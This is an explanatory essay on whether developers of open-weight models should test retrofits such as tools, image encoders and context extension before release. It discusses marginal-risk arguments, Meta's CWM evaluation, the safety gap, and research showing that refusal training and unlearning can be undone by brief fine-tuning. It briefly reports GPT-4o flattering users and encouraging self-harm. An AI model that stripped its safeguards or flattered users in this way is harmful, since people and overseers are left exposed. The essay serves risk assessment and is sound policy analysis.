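# Should developers of open-weight AI models test the upgrades others are likely to add before release?

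## How open models are released, tested and later extended

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that come out of training and determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and change it, and the developer cannot take it back. People therefore keep adding abilities to a model long after its developer has tested and published it. This raises the question of whether developers should test only the model they are about to publish or also the versions that others are likely to make from it.

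*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, and counts Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as open weights. The strongest open-weight models are close behind closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. *Open-weight models*, a running tally by the research group Epoch AI, put the average gap at four months in May 2026 and the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October.

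### Why a release is final

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI published in August 2025. Users were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing those copies.

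Deleting an open model within hours of its release can be too late to keep copies from spreading. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it the same day because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that taking down the download page can still slow the spread, and that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

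When a developer releases a model's weights, it also gives up its other controls. Operators of closed models usually filter requests and answers, and they can watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without filters, and no operator sees what they do. A test result can keep a model out of circulation only if the developer has it before release.

### What a test before release measures

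A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with severe harm, mainly in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Evaluators mostly use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), used biology questions that ask a model to find mistakes in a laboratory protocol, explain an unexpected result or supply practical know-how that experts rarely write down. Its cybersecurity tests used capture-the-flag challenges, which require the solver to break a deliberately weak program to recover a hidden string, and small emulated networks that the model had to work through step by step.

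Evaluators compare the model's scores with those of other models and, where they can, of human experts. They then judge whether the model has reached a threshold that the developer set in advance. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, when it makes novices meaningfully more able to create a known biological threat than they would be without it. Low scores are more conclusive than high ones. On the cyber tests, Wallace and colleagues treat a poor result as strong evidence that a model lacks key skills, but they don't treat a good result as proof that it has reached the threshold. Later upgrades complicate this because they can add skills that the model lacked when it was tested.

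A model's score also depends on the test set-up as well as its weights. The set-up includes which inputs the model accepts, which tools it can call, how much it may write before answering, and how much work the evaluators put into getting its best performance (called elicitation). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a modest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general-knowledge test, where gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9% without tools and 19.0% with them, using the same weights. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described capability evaluations as closer to snapshots of current performance than guides to the future. It wanted research on how much fine-tuning (further training), tool use and scaffolds (software that lets a model plan and work over many steps) would later raise performance.

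The shipped configuration is the model as its developer publishes it, with the inputs, context length and tools it came with. A retrofit is an ability that someone else adds after release, and a released model with one or more retrofits is a retrofitted configuration.

### How the three common retrofits work

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), takes account of the token's position, computes a likely next token, adds that to the sequence and starts again. The retrofits below all keep this procedure but change what can enter the sequence or how long it can get.

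Tool use needs a program that connects the model to the tool. The program gives the model a text description of the available tools and how to call them. To use a tool, the model writes a call, such as a search query, in the specified format and ends it with a marker. The program detects the marker, pauses the model, runs the call and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text and may write another call. This loop lets a model browse the web if the tool is a search engine. If the tool is a terminal, the window in which people type commands to a computer, the model can run a program, read the error message and try again.

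In *Toolformer*, an early case, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, to use tools. They had GPT-J insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text, then ran those calls. They kept a call only if seeing it with its result reduced the model's error in predicting the next words by a set amount, compared with seeing no call or a call without its result. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls included. The tools were only a calculator, a calendar, Wikipedia search, translation and a question-answering system, but the model clearly beat GPT-3, which was about 25 times its size, on three sets of fact-completion questions.

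Most of that training is now unnecessary because developers do it themselves. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse, run Python code and call any function that a user describes to it. To give it a terminal, a user only has to write the connecting software. Whether that counts as a retrofit is debatable, since the user is only adding a tool to a model that the developer already trained to call tools.

Image input takes more work. It starts from an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into a grid of vectors. The language model cannot use these directly, because they do not match the vectors it has for words. A small extra layer, the projector, translates them. If Z stands for the encoder's vectors and W for the projector's table of weights, the projector computes

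H = W · Z

and each vector in H has the same length as the vector for an ordinary word. The language model then receives the picture as a run of additional tokens next to the user's question.

An early example is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). They connected CLIP, a ready-made image encoder, to Vicuna, an open chat model that handled only text, through a projector that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. They first trained the projector alone on 595,000 captioned images, until its output led the language model to the right captions. They then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about images. GPT-4 had written those examples from captions and lists of object positions, without seeing the images. The encoder stayed unchanged throughout.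 *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA as the minimal template for this kind of model.

Context extension raises the number of tokens a model can handle at once, so that it can take in a whole book or keep track of a long run of tool calls. The obstacle is position. Many models mark a token's place by rotating its vector through angles that grow with its position, and Meta's first LLaMA had met only the first 2,048 positions in training. Beyond that point its internal scores for how strongly one token should draw on another could explode, and its predictions became about as bad as those of an untrained model. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, squeezed the new positions into the old range. With an old limit L and a new limit L′, the token at position m enters the model as

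m′ = m · L / L′

Rescaling compresses position numbers so that longer text fits within the range the model saw in training. If the limit rises from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, token 8,000 gets position 2,000. Its neighbours get fractional positions, which the rotation can also handle. Rescaling alone gave tolerable predictions at the new length, and about 1,000 steps of further training gave good ones, at lengths up to 32,768 tokens. When the team had trained on longer text without rescaling, more than 10,000 steps extended the limit from 2,048 to only 2,560. A blogger who writes as kaiokendev published much the same method shortly before the team did.

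Developers have also largely taken over the work of extending context windows. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) found that they most often do this in two stages before release, first to about 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. OpenAI extended gpt-oss to 131,072 tokens with the method from *YaRN* (2023), a successor to position interpolation. Outsiders now have less to gain from extending a model's context window than they did in 2023.

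*Extending Llama-3's Context Ten-Fold Overnight* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024), published between those dates, describes extending the context of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model from 8,000 tokens to 80,000. The extended model scored slightly lower on a standard test of short questions, which is the clearest published example of a drawback to extending a released model's context.

| Retrofit | Base model | Hardware | Training time |
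| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls (Schick and colleagues) | GPT-J | 8 A100 GPUs | up to 2,000 steps, no hours published |
| Image input (Liu and colleagues) | Vicuna | 8 A100 GPUs | within 4 hours, then within 10 hours |
| Context, 2,048 to as many as 32,768 tokens (Chen and colleagues) | LLaMA | 32 or 128 A100 GPUs | about 1,000 steps, no hours published |
| Context, 8,000 to 80,000 tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 8 A800 GPUs | 8 hours |

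None of the four gives a price, but some can be compared in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). LLaVA took at most 112 GPU-hours, and the overnight context extension took 64. OpenAI used 2.1 million, on a faster chip, to train gpt-oss-120b. The models in the table are small, and a large one would take more compute to retrofit, but the gap is so wide that retrofitting it would probably still take far less than training it.

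### Retrofits, safeguard removal and worst-case fine-tuning

A retrofit gives a model a new way to take in information or to act. Safeguard removal leaves the model's abilities unchanged but uses further training or editing to undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. This is common and takes little effort. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples and minutes of work can defeat even training methods meant to resist tampering.

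In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer trains its own model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, to find out before release how capable a skilled attacker could make it. The developer keeps the fine-tuned version private. OpenAI, which used this method on gpt-oss, calls it malicious fine-tuning.

In practice the three are often combined. A terminal is of little use to an attacker if the model refuses the task. Refusals also get in the way of evaluators. The published gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them, so the score did not measure what it knew. To measure capability, evaluators need a helpful-only version, which does not refuse. A model may also need practice using a tool in a particular field, so Wallace and colleagues included a web browser in their biology training. When several changes are combined, however, it is hard to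 tell which one raised the score.

### From March to June

Suppose a developer finishes a text-only model in March. Its evaluators make a helpful-only version, test it on written biology questions and some security puzzles, and find it below every threshold. The developer publishes the weights. In April a university group trains a projector and posts a version that accepts photographs. In May an unconnected programmer gives that version access to a terminal. By June anyone can download a model that reads laboratory images, runs analysis software on what it finds and keeps going until the task is done. Nobody has tested this model for dangerous capabilities, and the March result, though correct, applies only to the text-only model without these additions.

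The April step has a close real-life parallel. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b as a text-only model on 5 August 2025. Later that month, *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presented a family of vision models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of which used gpt-oss-20b as its language model. The training was far more extensive than LLaVA's, updating every weight in the model on roughly 250 billion tokens of text and image data. Retrofits can come from well-equipped laboratories as well as from small teams with eight GPUs.

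It is not obvious who should have tested the June model, or when. Casper and colleagues observe that chains of modification like this one, which often cross borders, make it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm. The programmer knew exactly which parts were in use, but probably had neither the test materials nor the expertise, and may not have thought of a weekend's work as releasing a model. The university group could have tested image input in April, but did not know that a terminal would be added. The original developer had the evaluators, the thresholds and, in March, the only real chance to hold the weights back, but it did not know what others would add in April and May. It could have built an image-reading version, estimated from a stronger model what such a version would do, or required a wider gap between its model's scores and the danger threshold. Each option takes time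 or money and depends on a guess about what strangers will build.

Should the developer have based its decision in March only on the model as released, or also on the upgraded versions it could have foreseen? If it should have considered upgraded versions, how many should it have tested, and how thoroughly?

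## The case for testing only the model as shipped

The simplest answer is that in March the developer should judge only the model it is about to publish. Hardly anyone defends this position explicitly. Parts of the case for it appear in comments that companies and campaigners sent the US government about draft guidance in 2024, and in academic work on how to judge the risk of a release. Meta later applied the academic argument to one of its own models.

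### Who answers for an added ability

The US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance of July 2024 on the misuse of powerful models dealt mainly with what their original developers should do. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI, objected that developers would have to "micromanage the downstream uses of models by deployers". Its example was summarising text, which carries little risk when the text lists a restaurant's lunch options and more when it concerns threats from a terrorist organisation. Only whoever builds the application knows what kind of text the model will summarise. The trade association SIIA, in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), likewise asked the institute to cover everyone who deploys or uses an open model, and to avoid "unrealistic expectations of developers".

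It makes sense for upgrades added after release to be tested by the people who add them. A programmer who gives the model a terminal can test the actual setup, whereas the original developer could only have tested a guess at it.

But the programmer's test comes too late to affect the release. Suppose the university group tests its image-reading version in April, finds it dangerous and keeps it private. The text-only weights are still public, and another group can repeat the work. People who add abilities in order to cause harm won't test anything, and the EU's rules cover only modifiers who use a large amount of computing power. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who favour openness, found no established norms for dividing responsibility between the developer of an open model and its users in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked developers to state which safety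 practices they had carried out and which they were leaving to others. The programmer may well be to blame for what the terminal makes possible, but the developer chose to publish in March and needed some view of what would follow.

### A list with no natural end

It is also hard for a developer to choose what to test. Ten possible retrofits can be combined in 1,023 ways, and each can be built well or badly. A developer that tests three versions has no principled reason for leaving out a fourth, and a good result may reassure people about versions nobody tested. The AI Alliance says a developer "cannot feasibly anticipate all possible use cases". SIIA adds that how much a developer can foresee depends on the model's openness, architecture and training, so a standard list of retrofits to test would suit some models badly.

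This rules out any promise to test every version, but it doesn't show that developers should test no modified versions, and the AI Alliance doesn't claim that it does. Later in the same comment, the Alliance accepts that open developers "can and should identify the most significant" misuse risks, and it asks for adversarial testing before release. Testing the shipped configuration also involves arbitrary choices, such as the time limit and the number of attempts. Evaluators normally state what they chose and why, and they could do the same for a short list of retrofits.

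### Marginal risk

Most of the weight of the case falls on a comparison with what people can already download. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. An early policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, invited people to judge open models in this way, against closed models or older technologies. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure with six steps:

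1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They argued that without a baseline, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. For example, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

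The marginal-risk procedure doesn't always favour release. In early 2024, when models were far weaker, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. But they found a considerable added risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people could fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and pass the result to others with no expertise. The paper that set out the procedure therefore counted harm from modified versions as part of the risk of releasing the original.

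The idea spread quickly. A US government report adopted it in July 2024, and Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, complained that the draft guidance had not. The guidance did tell developers to compare a new model's risks with those of existing models, but it hardly mentioned the benefits of openness, and Jung called it "inherently hostile to open sourcing AI models". By January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure for openness. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still advises comparing open releases with existing tools and closed models, although most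 evaluations don't do so systematically.

Applied to retrofits, the argument runs as follows. Let B be the best open model already available and N a new, weaker one. Write c(N) for how well N performs a dangerous task, and c(N + r) for how well it does so with a retrofit r. The developer measures

c(N) ≤ c(B)

and infers

c(N + r) ≤ c(B + r)

for any r that someone might add. Anyone who wants a dangerous combination would do better to attach the same terminal or image encoder to B. If the inference holds, the endless list stops mattering, because the developer can dismiss every item on it without building any of them.

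The inference holds only if upgrades don't change how the models rank. That is often a fair assumption, since a better model usually uses tools better, but it can fail. N may have been trained more on calling tools than B, or it may run on cheap hardware that has too little memory for B.

### Meta's test of Code World Model

The clearest application is *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025), which assessed Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight model with 32 billion weights that writes and reasons about code. Meta's framework sets its danger thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it requires comparing the model with others. The report concluded that CWM posed no frontier risks beyond those already present, and Meta released it.

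Song and colleagues compared CWM with three open models: gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. In the practical cyber tests, each model could use a command line and Python, and had ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The biology and chemistry tests were written questions, a few of which they repeated with a literature-search tool or with Python. They left out tasks that involved images or were too long for CWM's context window. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

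| Test | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity knowledge, multiple choice | 63.6 | 61.4 | 69.0 | 70.5 | – |
| Capture-the-flag, 40 challenges solved | 25.0 | 27.5 | 25.0 | 17.5 | – |
| Practice machines, average share of steps completed | 41.0 | 41.9 | 53.7 | 54.2 | – |
| Attacks on compiled programs, 12 challenges solved | 8.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 | – |
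| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 17.7 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 15.9 | – |
| Virology troubleshooting, text only | 23.8 | 40.7 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 22.0 |

CWM did not score highest on any of these, and none of the four models fully broke into any of the ten practice machines. The virology row shows how much the conclusion depends on comparing CWM with other models. CWM did about as well as the human experts, which might have called for caution if Meta had been judging it on its own. But gpt-oss-120b had scored 40.7% and was already public, so by this reasoning CWM added nothing to what was already available.

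The scores also give some reason to doubt that models keep the same order when tools are added. Llama 4 Maverick did best on the written cyber questions and worst on the capture-the-flag challenges, which required tools, while gpt-oss-120b did worst on the questions and best on the challenges. This shows that a ranking on written questions is a poor guide to a ranking on practical tasks. The results don't prove that tools caused the change, because the two tests differ in other ways and the gap between 7 and 11 solved challenges out of 40 is small. The literature-search test fits Meta's reasoning better, since the search tool raised scores greatly and CWM still did no better than comparable models. Song and colleagues warn that a good tool can hide differences between models, but if a retrofit brings a weak model level with a strong one, the weak one still adds little.

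Comparing scores alone also leaves out model size. CWM solved as many capture-the-flag challenges as Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion weights, 15 times as many as CWM. More people have a machine that can hold the smaller model.

### How small steps add up

The known weakness of marginal risk is that the baseline moves. Suppose every developer may publish a model that is slightly better than the best open one, by a margin m too small to count as meaningful. If the best open model starts at a score of B₀, then after n such releases it can reach

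Bₙ = B₀ + n · m

without anyone having broken the rule. With a margin of 3 points, five releases add 15. Margins like that are easy to miss, because the uncertainty on the virology scores in Meta's report was 6 to 8 points either way.

A strict rule that a new model must be no better than the best one already out wouldn't raise the limit by itself, but it would still let the least careful developer set the limit for everyone else. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned early on that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expected their competitors to. For open models in particular, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with earlier open releases "a slippery slope". The blog post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can make any unacceptable step acceptable by splitting it into smaller ones, and that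 ten companies each adding 1% of risk in a month add 10% between them. A footnote in the post acknowledges that plain addition overstates the total where the dangers overlap.

A model that is no better than its rivals can still add risk. Williams and colleagues argue that when a company relaxes its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, total misuse risk stays the same only if bad actors know about the more dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths can complement each other. The same conditions apply to open releases.

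One remedy is for developers to state which baseline they are using, as Alaga and Chen (2025) ask in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. They separate comparisons with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the riskiest models now available. The choice matters a great deal for upgrades. A developer using the second baseline can argue that any upgrade would help those other models at least as much. That argument does not work against the technology of 2023, so the developer has to assess how much risk the upgraded model adds over that baseline.

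Defenders of the moving baseline fairly reply that holding back one more model that is no better than those already public protects almost nobody, and that no single developer can lower the total risk. This is a good defence of a particular release but a much weaker one of a general policy, because someone has to monitor the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that anyone would notice a gradual rise unless a regulator or similar body were monitoring it.

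### Misusers who can't retrain a model

Song and colleagues left out worst-case fine-tuning because they assumed that a malicious user "is not an expert in large language model development". This assumption has some merit, since retraining a large model well takes data, hardware and practice. Kapoor and colleagues also list expertise and computing costs among the barriers that remain after weights become public. If few people can modify a model and few want to cause mass harm, very few people probably fit both descriptions.

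But misusers can rely on someone else's expertise. One skilled person can remove a model's refusals or give it a new ability and upload the result for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues found that people already share models without refusals, and giving a model access to a terminal may need no training. Developers should therefore consider the skill of the most capable person willing to share their work. Meta's own framework considers both states and highly skilled attackers, so the assumption about misusers' skill is narrower than the policy it was meant to serve.

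The mistake may not change the verdict on CWM. The same expert could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-Coder, and if this affected all the models alike, CWM would still be no better than the rest. Song and colleagues didn't test this, but they noticed that models sometimes offered general advice on a cyber challenge instead of attempting it, possibly because of their safety training, so some scores may understate the models' ability. Fine-tuning the models to remove that caution could widen or close the gap between them. Song and colleagues said they planned to include such fine-tuning in future reports.

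### Small developers

The last argument is that heavy duties could lead smaller developers to stop publishing open models. The AI Alliance warned that a patchwork of rules brings "costly compliance burdens that smaller companies cannot afford", and a university laboratory is unlikely to have a biosecurity team. If such developers stopped publishing, the public would lose some of the benefits Kapoor and colleagues see in open models, including competition and outside safety research that needs access to the weights. The AI Alliance also expects less responsible developers, perhaps under different rules, to carry on.

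Large companies make a similar complaint. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that in August 2026, as Meta returned to open releases, Mark Zuckerberg called for "removing the hurdles" that make it harder for American open models to compete. The two models Meta was opening were the largest American ones of their kind, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Whatever the tests cost, a company in that position can't claim to be as short of money as a university laboratory.

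The worry about small developers is a good reason to ask less of people who publish weak models, but not to excuse whoever publishes the strongest one. It also wouldn't make sense to base the exemption on the size of the developer or the model, since a small team can publish a powerful model and CWM matched a model 15 times as large on the capture-the-flag challenges.

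## The case for testing retrofitted configurations

People who want developers to test modified versions begin with something nobody disputes, which is that strangers will change an open model after its release. Their argument has four steps:

1. A developer can't reverse the release of a model's weights.
2. Changing a released model is cheap, and everyone expects people to do it.
3. A test of the shipped configuration gives only a lower bound on what the weights make possible.
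4. The developer therefore needs evidence about modified versions before it decides to release.

Most people who argue this way are thinking of safeguard removal. Evidence about uncovering abilities a model already has may not apply to retrofits, which add new ones.

### The release is permanent

The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the developer of an open-weight model can't recall its weights or make sure that existing copies receive safety updates. This problem is worse because some retrofits don't exist yet at release. If someone works out a year later how to make a model dangerous by connecting it to a new tool, the operator of a closed model can block the tool, but the developer of an open one can do little more than publish a warning.

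A fair objection is that a released model matters less over time, even though the release is permanent. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a model that looks alarming at release may be ordinary within a year, and an attacker would then pick a newer one. This shortens the period a developer has to consider but doesn't eliminate it, especially for a small model that runs on modest hardware.

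A developer can also delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged deployment, in which the developer first gives partial access and watches for unexpected uses. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. While a model is hosted, the developer can see which tools people connect, because users can often supply their own. The developer learns much less about image input, since outsiders generally can't attach an encoder until they have the weights. Staged deployment also won't reveal the plans of attackers who wait for the weights.

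### Modification is cheap, and developers invite it

The US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that open weights significantly lower the barrier to fine-tuning a model, for both good and bad purposes. People have fine-tuned thousands of text models to stop refusing requests, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

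Those cases involve fine-tuning. For retrofits, some of the best evidence comes from people who welcome them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* counts a robust "harness" ecosystem among the benefits of openness. A harness is the software around a model, similar to a scaffold. Claude Code, for example, is a harness that turns Anthropic's closed Claude models into a product for writing software. Anyone can build a harness for an open model, while the company behind a closed model will build only a limited number. A developer that publishes weights partly for this reason can foresee that someone will add a terminal.

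One objection is that the largest open models are hard to retrofit. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute and expertise. The retrofits with published training costs mostly involved models of 13 billion weights or fewer, so they provide little evidence about a model a hundred times larger. The objection is stronger for image input, which needs training, than for tools, which may need only a connecting program. Someone who can't run a large model at home can also rent the hardware.

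Retrofits that take little compute may be quite different from the powerful ones. LLaVA took at most 112 GPU-hours, but the laboratory that gave gpt-oss-20b image input trained the combined model on roughly 250 billion tokens. It would be a mistake to assume that a retrofit made with LLaVA's compute would perform as well as the second model. A developer that wants to know what a small group could do has to test a retrofit that a small group could build.

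### What a test of the shipped model can't rule out

The lower-bound argument is simple enough to write down. Let s be the score that evaluators measure, c(N) the best that the shipped model N can do on the same task, and c(N + r) the best it can do with a retrofit r. Then, leaving aside luck and measurement error,

s ≤ c(N) ≤ max c(N + r)

where the maximum covers every possible retrofit and also the choice to add nothing. The gap between s and c(N) comes from weak elicitation, for example when evaluators miss the best prompt or allow too few attempts. The gap between c(N) and the maximum comes from what other people add.

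The inequality on the right holds without an experiment. Anyone can leave a model as it is, so the best available version can't be worse than the shipped one. A retrofit may lower a score, as the overnight context extension of Llama 3 did slightly on short questions, but nobody has to use it.

*Capability evaluations are not on track*, from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), warns that later improvements of this kind make even current evaluation results hard to interpret.

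In *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues tested the elicitation side of the argument experimentally. They observed that ordinary testing, in which evaluators send a model inputs and read its outputs, can only give a lower bound on its worst possible behaviour. They then took the leading techniques for removing harmful capabilities from a model, often called unlearning, and tried to bring the capabilities back in eleven ways. Five of these changed only the model's inputs, while the other six changed its weights or the intermediate values it computes while running.

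Fine-tuning could undo even state-of-the-art unlearning methods within 16 steps. That is little work compared with extending LLaMA's context window, which took about 1,000 steps, though steps differ in size from one project to another. Other defences last longer, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the limit for the best tamper-resistant unlearning at several hundred steps.

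Che and colleagues also found that they could use the results of attacks that changed the model to predict how well new input-based attacks would do, and that these predictions tended to be cautious. An evaluator who can modify a model can therefore learn about prompts nobody has tried yet, which is useful for closed models too. A model's resistance to different attacks also varied along only a few underlying dimensions. If that holds more widely, a few well-chosen attacks could stand in for a long list.

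Che and colleagues studied suppressed capabilities, which a model had learned and someone had then tried to remove. They didn't measure what a terminal, an image encoder or a longer context adds, so their results give no reason to think that a model's gain from a terminal predicts its gain from an image encoder. If gains from some upgrades did predict gains from others, developers could test a few rather than all of them, which would answer the complaint that the list of modifications never ends.

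The more serious objection to the lower-bound argument is that it says nothing about size. The maximum could be far above c(N) or barely above it, and the inequality would be true either way. Suppose the danger threshold is T, and write g(r) for the points that a retrofit adds to the shipped model's score. The retrofit takes a model from below the threshold to it or past it only if

g(r) ≥ T − c(N)

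If the threshold is 50 and the shipped model scores 30, a retrofit that adds 5 points leaves it below the threshold, while one that adds 25 puts it above. If the shipped model already scores 55, it exceeds the threshold on its own, so the developer doesn't need to build a retrofit to test.

So the four steps don't quite establish the conclusion. The argument also requires that realistic retrofits sometimes improve a model enough to push it over a threshold, which only measurements can show.

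The bound also applies only to test scores, and a high score on written questions doesn't prove that a model would help a novice in a laboratory.

### Hidden abilities and added ones

The clearest measurements of how much modification can matter concern safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published free software for measuring what they call the safety gap:

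safety gap = dangerous capability without safeguards − dangerous capability with them

"The Safety Gap Toolkit" tests two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It compares the models with and without safeguards, using several removal methods, on biochemical and cyber capabilities, refusal rates and text quality. Checking text quality is sensible because a crude edit can stop a model from refusing but also leave it writing nonsense. Removing the safeguards substantially increased the models' effective dangerous capabilities, and the increase was greater in larger models.

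A likely reason the gap widens is that larger models know more. If a model refuses nearly every dangerous request, its score with safeguards stays near zero whatever its size, so the gap is roughly what it would score if it cooperated. On this reading, the result strongly supports testing a helpful-only version, especially of a large model, but it isn't evidence about retrofits. Larger models may also gain more from tools, but Dombrowski and colleagues didn't measure that.

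GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. On tasks like these, removing safeguards would add almost nothing to GLM-5.2's capability, so its safety gap would be close to zero. That small gap isn't reassuring, because the published model is already its own helpful-only version. Any further rise in capability would have to come from more training, better elicitation or a retrofit.

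The opposite case is a model with little dangerous knowledge to uncover. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford filtered harmful material out of a model's training data. They found that this could be more than ten times as effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that filtering doesn't stop a model from using such material when a search tool supplies it. A developer who tested the model by fine-tuning it as an attacker would, but without a search tool, could therefore be falsely reassured by a low score.

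This is probably the best reason to test retrofits separately, because a fine-tuning test could miss the problem altogether. A person with the same search tool could find the same documents, so the model would add risk only if it could explain or apply them better than the person could. Developers could measure this by comparing the model with the search tool against people who have only the tool.

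### How much evidence a release decision needs

The UK AI Security Institute gives the most specific official advice on testing modified models. It recommends full-access audits, in which auditors receive the weights and can change the model themselves. The institute considers testing through inputs and outputs alone useful, but says it doesn't let auditors assess risks that involve modification. It calls worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". It rates full-access audits and filtering training data as the two most important techniques for managing open models, though it describes its ratings as its researchers' best guesses.

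*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly says that a worst-case assessment of an open model requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. The advice in both documents concerns fine-tuning. An auditor with full access could also attach an image encoder or extend the context window, but the institute doesn't ask for this. It is reasonable to cite the institute's advice in support of testing retrofits, but doing so extends the advice to a case it doesn't discuss.

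The blog post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* makes a more demanding version of the argument. It says that only OpenAI has committed to testing versions specialised for particular tasks, and finds limited evidence that the company has followed through. A commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it, partly because other people keep building better scaffolds. The author largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. Testing the versions a developer already has is a useful minimum for open models too. A developer that has connected its model to a terminal for its own engineers can't say that such a version was impossible to foresee or too expensive to build.

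Opponents of mandatory review also cite the changes people make to open models after release, but as a reason not to require review. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that a review before release suits a closed model, which is a defined object under its developer's control, but not an open model, which "begins a different life once published". This is a good argument against treating a pass as a guarantee. It also weakens the case for relying on a test of the shipped configuration, since people will soon modify it.

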